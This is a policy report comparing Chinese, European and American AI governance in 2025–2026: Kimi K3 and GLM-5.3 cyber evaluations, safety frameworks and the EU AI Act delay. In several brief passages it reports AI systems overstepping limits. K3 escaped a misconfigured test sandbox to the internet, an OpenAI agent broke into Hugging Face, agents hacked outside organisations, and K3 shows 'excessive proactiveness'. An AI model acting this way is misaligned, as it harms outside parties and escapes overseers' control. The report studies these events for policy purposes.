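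The NDRC repeated the promise at a press conference on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that the country still had no national law specifically on AI. On 6 November the legislature ratified the agreement to establish WAICO and adopted laws on corruption, Antarctica and water, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, but none on AI.

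China regulates AI despite the delay. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, a lawyers' overview, finds the basic structure of regulation largely in place, with laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information and narrower rules for particular services. China still lacks a law that covers dangerous AI systems regardless of their purpose, including systems a company uses only internally.

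### Local governments and DeepSeek

State-owned companies and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's R1 model in the months after its release in January 2025, so local government offices are a good place to see whether safeguards came before or after deployment. Sheehan cites a later assessment of that adoption as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

National guidance came in October, after the rush. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the NDRC, allows officials to use AI to answer the public's questions, draft documents, watch for burst pipes and predict disasters, among other tasks. The models are to have a "supportive" role. For common tasks such as drafting, departments should choose products already registered with the CAC. They should test systems before launch, label AI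 output, warn users about its limits, and have people or other models check answers to the public. They must keep state secrets out of unclassified systems.

The 2023 measures already covered chatbots that cities offered to residents, but they exempt internal use, so they did not cover models that officials used among themselves. For drafting, sorting complaints and preparing decisions, the specific safeguards therefore came more than half a year after deployment.

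Under the guidelines, departments should also avoid "digital formalism", meaning technology adopted for show. Examples include duplicate systems, projects started without review, forced use, and the "blind pursuit of technological leadership". Such a specific list suggests that some officials have already made these mistakes, though the guidelines do not name any. The proposed remedy is for counties to normally use the models of the government above them instead of building their own. This saves money and leaves fewer systems to check, but a fault in a province's model can then reach every county at once.

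AI is unlikely to keep its supportive role. Yicai Global reported in *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding* that Li Chao, an NDRC spokesperson, wants the evaluation of public tenders to move to "AI-led review with human assistance". Baotou plans to have AI replace staff for routine public enquiries. The October guidelines set no penalties, so a department that gives AI more than a "supportive" role breaks no binding rule.

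Beijing has also had to correct the rush to build data centres. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes local governments racing to build them to meet targets, often without checking whether the local grid could supply them. The new national plan tries to restrain such projects and to send work to centres with spare capacity. An NDRC official had warned against "disorderly competition and blind expansion" three days after the State Council published AI Plus. Yet in May 2026 Baotou was still encouraging its counties to build high-performance computing clusters. These corrections mostly concern wasted money rather than injured people, which may reflect what officials choose to report.

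### Whether rapid adoption could backfire

In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer considers two ways AI Plus could go wrong. The plan could fail because investment falls short, local governments duplicate each other's projects, or the technology proves harder to use than expected. China would then have to look for growth elsewhere. Singer worries more that the plan could succeed too well and change society faster than the state can respond.

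His main example is graduates. A student may choose a subject at 18 and find at 22 that AI has transformed the field. If jobs for graduates of good universities disappear, the party faces discontent among people who did everything it asked. In 2025, technology companies switched off AI functions across the country to protect the university entrance exam, the *gaokao*, while students sat it. Sheehan also cites the protests by taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan against Baidu's driverless taxis.

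These cases make the mechanism believable but do not show how large its effect is. Singer suggests that each percentage point of growth from AI could bring a corresponding increase in disruption, but offers no evidence for that proportion. He also accepts that AI may create jobs nobody can yet imagine, and that China is already changing what its universities teach. He does identify a harm that longer safety testing would not prevent, because an AI system that works perfectly can still put people out of work.

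Chinese officials have not answered Singer directly, but the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) comes closest to a reply. In it, an official says that agents have reached large-scale use and that their independence and wide permissions create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour. The official concludes that the state needs to coordinate development and security. More generally, early use reveals risks, and regulators can then write rules that fit them.

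The companion rules are good evidence for this. Before millions of people had used such apps, few regulators would have thought of two-hour reminders or a duty to let users leave. A rule written in advance might have banned harmless products and failed to address users' dependence on the apps. But the first users bear the harm while regulators learn, in this case for nearly eleven months after the State Council began encouraging the apps.

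This way of learning works best when people can notice harm quickly and undo it. It works better for a badly designed app than for a profession that shrinks over five years, because by the time the statistics are clear, graduates have already missed the start of their careers. It works for agents only if their mistakes stay small. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think they will, because people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or switch it off. That is true as long as the operator sets and keeps those limits. But each limit also makes the agent less useful, so an official with a 70% target to meet has a reason to prefer loose limits.

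One sentence in the AI Plus plan calls for assessments of employment risk. Sheehan had not previously seen so senior a document address the subject directly. By November 2026 officials were also promising to monitor job displacement and protect affected workers, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest of press reports. The plan sets dates for adoption but does not specify a level of job losses at which adoption should slow.

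## The release of Kimi K3 and safety work at Chinese AI companies

The Chinese government sets targets and writes rules, but companies decide most of what happens between training a model and releasing it. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model. Fortune (2026) dated the launch to 16 July, while The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), reported from Beijing, gave 17 July, the day Xi spoke in Shanghai. DigiChina called the release "seemingly coordinated" with the conference, but offered no evidence beyond the timing.

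### What Moonshot released and what it tested

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which made it the largest open-weight model to date. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI conceded that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but said it outperformed the other models tested. At first, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's apps and its paid service for programmers. The company promised to publish the weights by 27 July and did so that day.

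The licence requires a business that sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). This condition protects Moonshot's income and has no bearing on misuse. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) described the terms as a modified MIT licence, a standard and very permissive kind. Willison points out that Moonshot used that name for its previous model's licence and has dropped it.

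Moonshot published far less about safety. One of the three limitations in its launch post is "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions for users when their instructions are unclear. Moonshot advises anyone who needs firm limits to write them into the model's instructions. The company is candid about a kind of unauthorised action by agents that worries Chinese regulators, but it leaves customers to prevent it. Neither the post nor the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, reports any safety tests, although the card gives scores on 45 other benchmarks.

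The card comes closest to the subject in a footnote on an in-house coding test that includes some cybersecurity tasks. Out of 80 tasks, Fable 5 refused one and switched to a fallback on 13, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten. Moonshot lists no refusals for K3. The footnote is meant to make the comparison of coding skill fair, so it presents refusals as lost points rather than as a safeguard.

Moonshot may have tested Kimi K3 more than it advertised. Diogenes's *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the model's 47-page technical report, lists a cyber-capability evaluation separately from third-party results. But the report and the weights came out together, so outsiders had no chance to respond to the report before the weights were public. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot did not submit the model to the White House's voluntary 30-day review.

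The best early evidence came from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They tested K3 through Moonshot's service and published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on a test of turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in this field. K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

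These results were fairly reassuring about K3's skill, though the simulated network had no active defenders and the sample was small. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal cannot do that with the public versions, so K3 may be more useful to an attacker than its lower scores suggest. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that K3 also reached the internet from a misconfigured test environment during cybersecurity tests in Britain, causing no direct harm.

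### Washington's reaction

American officials and advisers talked mostly about losing the race. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, responded to the release with "This is how you lose the AI race" and blamed American regulation, according to *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026). He saw a Chinese company's fast release as a reason for the United States to have fewer rules. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment behaved similarly when an opponent had just made an unsafe move.

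Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 by "distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of another (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said the company had used Nvidia chips that American law bars it from having. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan 2026, *White House*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen 2026) saw no evidence for the distillation claim and pointed to K3's technical innovations. Zvi thinks distillation clearly contributed but doesn't come close to explaining the whole model.

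If Kratsios was right, Moonshot broke rules that protect American companies and American security. Neither accusation is about whether K3 might harm its users or anyone else.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that by 28 July Silicon Valley was debating whether Washington should ban Chinese open models. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argued that a ban would backfire because developers everywhere else could still download the model, so American researchers would lose a tool that foreign attackers kept. This argument is persuasive about cyberattacks from abroad, but it is a weaker case for letting American banks and power companies build on K3, because a government can reasonably restrict what its own critical industries use even if it cannot control use elsewhere.

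### Why open weights sharpen the dispute

Open weights make both the benefits and the risks of a model arrive sooner. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once it published the weights, other companies could run K3 on their own computers. Willison counted seven providers of K3 on one marketplace when the weights came out, most of them charging the same as Moonshot. A ministry or hospital with its own machines can also run an open model without sending data to China, and no foreign company can cut it off.

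K3 offers less of that last benefit than the word "open" suggests, and less than smaller open models do. Moonshot recommends running it on a cluster of 64 or more specialised chips, which few hospitals anywhere own. Most users in poor countries would have to rent K3 from a hosting company, much as they rent closed models.

Releasing K3's weights is risky because nobody can take them back. In June 2026 the American government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, as The Straits Times noted, but no government can do that to K3. A company that keeps its weights private can also ban an abusive user or add a filter overnight, as OpenAI did when the China Media Project's researchers tested its old loophole. These protections are separate from the model itself. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), they are largely absent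 for open weights, which makes testing before release especially important. Training a model to refuse does not solve the problem either. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, warns that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards.

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who now works at Tsinghua University, gave the best-known Chinese defence of open models at a discussion around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. She argued that openness is a safety measure because anyone can examine an open model and find its faults, while the big American companies keep their models hidden. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety, replied that criminals can use an open model too, but agreed that it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

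Both of them were partly right, and their disagreement depends on what happens after somebody finds a fault. With ordinary open-source software, the finder publishes a repair and careful users install it. A repaired AI model also protects careful users, but an attacker who wants the fault keeps the old copy. Fu's argument therefore works well for faults that harm the user, such as bad medical advice or a hidden bias, but poorly for abilities that can be used to harm other people.

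Defenders use these models too. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, the site where Moonshot and many others publish their weights. Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (now called Z.ai), in its response. One incident does not establish whether open models are used more often for attack or defense, but this one is evidence against the view that keeping a model closed makes it safe.

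Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's institute found recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier on narrow cyber tasks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders can use the gap to find and repair flaws with the best closed models before everyone has a similar tool, so the case for publishing open models without tests weakens as that interval shrinks. Clark's company, Anthropic, sells closed models, but the British government made the measurement.

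### Possible limits from Beijing, and a two-week delay

Despite Xi's support for open source, media reports suggested that Beijing was considering limits on access to Chinese open models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says people had begun to doubt that Chinese companies could keep publishing open models, because bigger models cost more to train, so their makers need more revenue, and because more powerful models are more dangerous to release.

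K3's licence is evidence of the first pressure. The previous licence required only that very large businesses display the model's name, whereas the new one requires large hosting companies to negotiate. Zvi also cites a report that Moonshot had told investors it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months. Whatever Beijing decides, a company that has to show shareholders a profit has more reason to keep its next model to itself.

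Outsiders could tell the motive behind any official limit by where it applied. If Beijing feared that foreigners would learn from Chinese models, it would block downloads abroad but let Chinese companies keep sharing weights with each other. If it feared misuse or loss of control, the limit would have to apply at home as well, since Chinese criminals can download a model too. The motives can overlap, and officials would probably call both *anquan*.

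A Chinese company provided evidence of the second pressure within a month. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 through its own service on 14 August and acknowledged in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the test of 41 flaws, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, while the best American models in Z.ai's table scored between 76% and 78%. Z.ai had only trained the same underlying model further. Within about three weeks, the governments' finding that open models were far behind in this field had become much less reassuring.

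Z.ai withheld the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, then published them under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with such skills. He was criticising a competitor, but his warning may still be right.

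The delay is a small but real case of a company putting safety ahead of development, and this time safety has its ordinary English sense. It also fits Schaefer's prediction of more testing before release better than Colville's prediction that national strategy would win. But Z.ai still released the weights, and the published model card shows no change to the model's abilities. A two-week evaluation reduces risk only if a bad result could stop the release, or if the partners use the time to fix what the model can break. Z.ai did not state in the model card what result would have made it keep the weights private.

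### Promises, a network and a framework

Chinese companies had promised some of this work long before K3. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed a pledge from an industry alliance with close ties to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and be open about what their models can and cannot do. Colville questioned what they meant by *anquan*, but in any case the pledge is voluntary and sets no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. Zhipu had gone further in May 2024 as the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit, which may help explain why it was the company that waited.

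The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, with Fu Ying among its leading figures. It acts abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, reverses the order and calls the body a research network. "Network" is more accurate, because Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the several other member institutions each keep their own staff and priorities. The association gives foreign scientists a point of contact, but it has no authority to require Moonshot to hand over a model for testing.

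The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most detailed Chinese work on extreme risks. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, Brian Tse's safety organisation. The framework sets two thresholds for each danger. If a model crosses the yellow line, its developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. An official who has to "coordinate development and security" needs a rule like this, which sets in advance the point at which development must stop.

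The laboratory then tested Chinese and Western models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and a few reasoning models were there for deception or self-replication. These results are now old. A year later K3 could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company network, which was a different test but suggests that the risk had grown. The framework is also not binding, and it would matter much more if the CAC made compliance a condition of release.

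*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes a way to give such thresholds official force. Chinese emergency law divides disaster management into prevention, warning, response and recovery, and the authorities are extending this system to AI. According to the paper, the first two stages resemble the frontier safety policies of Western companies, which name the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and the precautions it will take at each level. China could therefore require such policies under a system its officials already understand, without waiting for the delayed general AI law.

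The fit is good for models that companies keep on their own computers. The later stages can do much less about open weights, because the authorities cannot recall a file from computers abroad as they can order a factory to shut down. Safety then depends almost entirely on prevention, and on companies reporting bad test results that would delay their own products.

### How Chinese and Western developers compare

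Three kinds of evaluator have compared developers, and each has an interest in the outcome. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on chips. Developers also test rivals' models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares the Beam model with K3 to help judge how much biological risk Beam adds.

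| Evaluator and date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Outside experts grade eight companies' policies and practices on 35 indicators | Anthropic and OpenAI C+; Google DeepMind C; xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek D; Alibaba D− |
| CAISI, September 2025 | Tests of DeepSeek and American models, including malicious requests with a common trick for bypassing refusals | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, the American models with 8% |
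| CAISI, July 2026 | Tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards | Blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models; possibly more robust to attack than other Chinese open models |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026 | Ten people with Beam and ten with K3 attempt a biology task on paper | Mean score 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with K3 |

The averages in the last row are misleading because the difference between them depends largely on one K3 user, who scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. Without that person, the K3 average falls to about 1.1. The test also included no laboratory work, so it cannot show whether anybody's plan would have succeeded. The Beam report claims only a "slight" advantage, which seems right.

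CAISI's 2025 results are much harder to explain away, because chance or small differences in method could not account for a gap of 94% to 8%. They also agree with what the China Media Project found informally. CAISI's framing is easier to question, because it announced in the same release that DeepSeek lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption", and only one of these is about safety. CAISI also counted censorship as a risk. A model that deflects questions about the Uyghurs scores well under the Chinese standard and badly with CAISI, so a Chinese developer cannot satisfy both governments with the same answers to political questions.

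Concordia AI runs a monitoring project that compares the dangerous abilities and safeguards of Chinese, American and European models. Measuring both is sensible because a weak model with poor safeguards may do less harm than a strong one with good safeguards. Concordia has an interest in the results, since it helped write the Shanghai framework and wants foreigners to take Chinese safety work seriously.

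Differences in disclosure explain part of the gap in the institute's grades. Its experts rely heavily on what companies publish or tell them, so a company that tests thoroughly but doesn't report it gets a poor grade. Disclosure cannot explain CAISI's results, however, because CAISI tested the models directly. Moonshot also had the space and willingness to publish results, since its model card lists 45 benchmarks.

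Limited resources do not excuse Meta, which received the same grade as DeepSeek despite having far more money. They are a better excuse for a start-up that ran out of computing capacity in three days, but Z.ai allowed two weeks for outside testing in a fiercely competitive market. It is also hard to describe the gap as one between China and the West, because the grades separate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from every other company on the list, including Meta and xAI.

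The tests themselves may contribute, because many are in English and a Chinese company may have trained its model to refuse mainly in Chinese. The English tests include the 88 safety tasks on which *K2-Horizon* (2026) compared its own models with K3 and one from DeepSeek. Some testers also examine the bare model, while others examine the complete product with its filters. The complete product matters most to the public when a model is closed, but the bare model matters most when it is open, because that is what an attacker can download.

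Priorities probably explain most of the rest, and regulators have helped to set them. China's generative AI standard requires hundreds of test questions on political and discriminatory content but none on whether a model will attack a computer network. A company with limited time will work first on the test that can keep its product off the market. The regulator had never asked K3's developer about cyberattacks, so the model's failure to refuse them in the government tests is unsurprising.

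## The European Union's AI Act and the move to delay it

Unlike China's regulator, the European Union (EU) requires companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to assess the risk of cyberattacks. This requirement is part of its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and is the best evidence for the claim that the West puts safety first. But in July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's most demanding part about a week before companies would have had to comply with it.

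### How the Act works

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, mostly by their use. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and software that reads employees' emotions, according to *AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The next level, high risk, covers listed sensitive uses, such as marking exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan, as well as safety parts of products that the EU already regulates, such as surgical robots. At the third level, companies only have to disclose their use of AI, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or by labelling a deepfake. The Act places no duties on other systems. When the Commission was preparing the law, it expected about 85% of AI systems to fall into this last group, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

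A company that sells software for sorting job applications will have to do most of the work of complying with the Act before its first sale. It must look for risks of harm from the software and reduce them, check the quality of its training data, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee the results. It must also enter the software in an EU database and give employers instructions for use. The company assesses its own compliance, because among the listed sensitive uses only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor.

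The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm if their model may pose "systemic risk", a category that can include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks, the last of which China's generative AI standard omits.

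By December 2026 the bans, the transparency rules and the duties for general-purpose models applied, but the high-risk duties did not. General-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, order changes, have the model withdrawn and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It prefers to start with talks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office has few people for the job. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*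 counted 145 staff, with 34 in the compliance team and 38 in the safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but whether it gets them depends on the 2027 budget.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's text, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory test in which the model reaches an outside organisation's computers fits neither description well. China's 2023 measures have a similar gap.

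### From the Draghi report to the omnibus

Pressure to loosen the Act began almost as soon as it became law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness at the Commission's request. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity largely because of its weak technology sector, and that it needed far more investment. He also blamed complicated and overlapping digital rules, which burden small companies most.

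The point about small companies is sound, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. But the AI Act cannot have caused the gap that Draghi described, since it had been in force for only a month and none of its duties applied yet. The Act also binds foreign companies that sell in Europe, so an American rival bears the same costs there. A European start-up is still at a disadvantage if Europe is its first market, because an American one can grow at home before it has to comply.

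On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the digital omnibus on AI. It would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. As the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains, the rules would apply to the listed uses six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, and to regulated products twelve months after. The latest possible dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. CMS described the aim as "practical optimisation" rather than deregulation. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out the drawback that companies would be preparing for a deadline that could change.

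Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, eventually replaced the conditional start with fixed dates, the latest in the proposal. Talks stalled in late April 2026 over AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours. The deal exempted machinery from most of the Act, and AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* links this exemption to lobbying by Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor.

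Parliament approved the omnibus in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, more than a quarter of the votes cast. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) states that the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty. The law firm Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) notes that the final text appeared on 24 July. Companies therefore could not be sure that the deadline would move until nine days before the original date.

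Banks, which use AI for credit scoring, welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). Civil society groups had warned that a delay could substantially weaken oversight, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026*, which does not name the groups. By contrast, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and criticizes the changes as "more cosmetic than real".

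### What changed

The old dates below come from the original Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), and the new ones come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
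| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

For some systems the delay will be permanent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus as adopted, exempts a high-risk system if the same type and model was on the market before the new starting date and its design does not change significantly. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later date extends it to another sixteen months of products. A company could launch software in November 2027 for sorting job applications and never have to meet the high-risk requirements. Companies usually update such products, which should limit the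 damage, but the exemption also gives them a reason to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The omnibus also weakened several duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to take measures to support this. If a company decides that its system is not high-risk despite being on the list of sensitive uses, it now has to enter less information about the system in the EU database. The omnibus also lets more small and medium-sized companies use simplified documents or quality controls. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028, and how much protection is lost depends on how well it does this.

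One change allows more companies to process sensitive personal data, such as information about ethnicity or health, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. This reduces privacy but may help prevent discrimination.

The list of sensitive uses stayed the same, as the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) notes, and so did most of the requirements that will apply to them. The eight original bans and the duties for general-purpose models also remain. A new and fairly strict ban on sexual deepfake tools covers both tools built for the purpose and general image generators that can easily produce such pictures and lack reasonable safeguards. The AI Office gained powers to inspect the premises of companies it supervises and impose daily penalties.

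### What compliance costs

The high-risk duties have never applied, so the figures for their cost are forecasts. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The Korean report *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (Song [송], 2026) gives about €29,300 per system per year. Both figures are second-hand and may not measure the same things. In the omnibus, legislators describe the burden as heavier than expected but give no figure.

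Compliance, at roughly €29,300 a year, would take about 15% of the income of a start-up whose only product earns €200,000, and about 0.015% of a bank's €200 million in lending income. The sixteen-month delay would save a company that had not begun to prepare roughly €39,000 per system. A company that had already done the work would save little and would now compete with rivals that had waited.

An effect on investment would be harder to detect. Investors may have avoided European AI companies because they expected strict rules, but they also had other reasons, such as Europe's smaller venture capital market, so a gap between European and American totals cannot isolate the Act's effect. A convincing test would compare investment in high-risk fields, such as recruitment software, with investment in fields the Act does not regulate, both in Europe and elsewhere.

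### Growth or late standards

The EU says it delayed the rules because the means of complying with them, such as official standards, were not ready on time. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. Without one, it has to decide for itself what the law requires of, say, its training data, and hope that the regulator agrees. The omnibus also cites the late creation of national authorities, which member states should have designated by August 2025, so governments were using their own lateness as a reason to postpone.

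Much of what happened fits this explanation. The dates did not change for the duties on general-purpose models, whose developers already had a code of practice to follow. Under the Commission's original proposal, the high-risk rules could have taken effect well before December 2027 if the standards had been ready. That would be a strange choice if the Commission had only wanted to relieve industry.

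However, missing standards do not explain why the omnibus relaxed the duty to train staff or treated machinery separately. The fixed dates also mean that the start of the high-risk rules no longer depends on the standards, so the rules cannot start early even if the standards are finished early. Raposo notes that the language surrounding the omnibus was about simplification and protecting Europe's competitiveness, and the American government was also pressing for looser rules.

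Companies could have complied with the rules for most of the listed uses. By contrast, no chatbot developer could have met the accuracy requirement that China removed when it softened its 2023 draft. A European company could have assessed its recruitment software without a standard, though at a higher cost and with more legal risk. Compliance would have been harder where the law requires an outside assessor, because there might have been too few qualified bodies to do the work. The EU could have started the rules on time for uses that don't need an outside assessor, and held back fines from companies that made a serious effort to comply. That would have protected people sooner but left companies with less legal certainty.

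Late standards probably made some delay likely, while concern about growth influenced its length and most of the other changes. Whatever the motive, the delay postponed the Act's safeguards against unfair decisions in hiring, education and credit by at least sixteen months. The EU kept to its timetable for the most capable models, where the possible harm is greatest.

### The European formula

The EU's official language is closer to China's than the common account suggests. Article 1 of the Act lists several purposes: a better internal market, wider use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, strong safeguards against its harmful effects, and support for innovation. The Commission argues that people and companies adopt AI more slowly when they do not trust it, so rules that build trust should increase its use. Ding Xuexiang makes the same argument with his comparison to a car's brakes. According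 to ORF Middle East, a think tank, some ethicists who helped draft the guidelines behind the Act have called it "ethics-washing", meant to calm the public and speed up adoption.

The two formulas protect different things. The Act covers health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, and excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. *Anquan* includes national security and the party's hold on power. The EU also spells out its minimum requirements, which Xi has not done for his "bottom line" of security. A European company can read which logs it must keep and what a person must be able to oversee, and it can challenge a fine in court.

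European legislators deny the trade-off much as Chinese leaders do. They wrote in the omnibus that they were helping companies "without reducing the level of protection" the Act seeks. The final goal is unchanged in most cases, but a person whom a hiring system rejects unfairly in early 2027 will have only older laws on data protection and discrimination to rely on. Because of the postponement, the EU also cannot find out until at least December 2027 whether its high-risk rules make people trust AI more.

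## American AI policy and the Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

The United States had a rule for the most powerful AI models before the European Union did, but later dropped it. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which did not need a vote in Congress. The order used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold the EU chose for systemic risk. Companies also had to report how they guarded the model's weights and what their safety tests had found, but they did not need permission to release it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports regular.

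### From repeal to review

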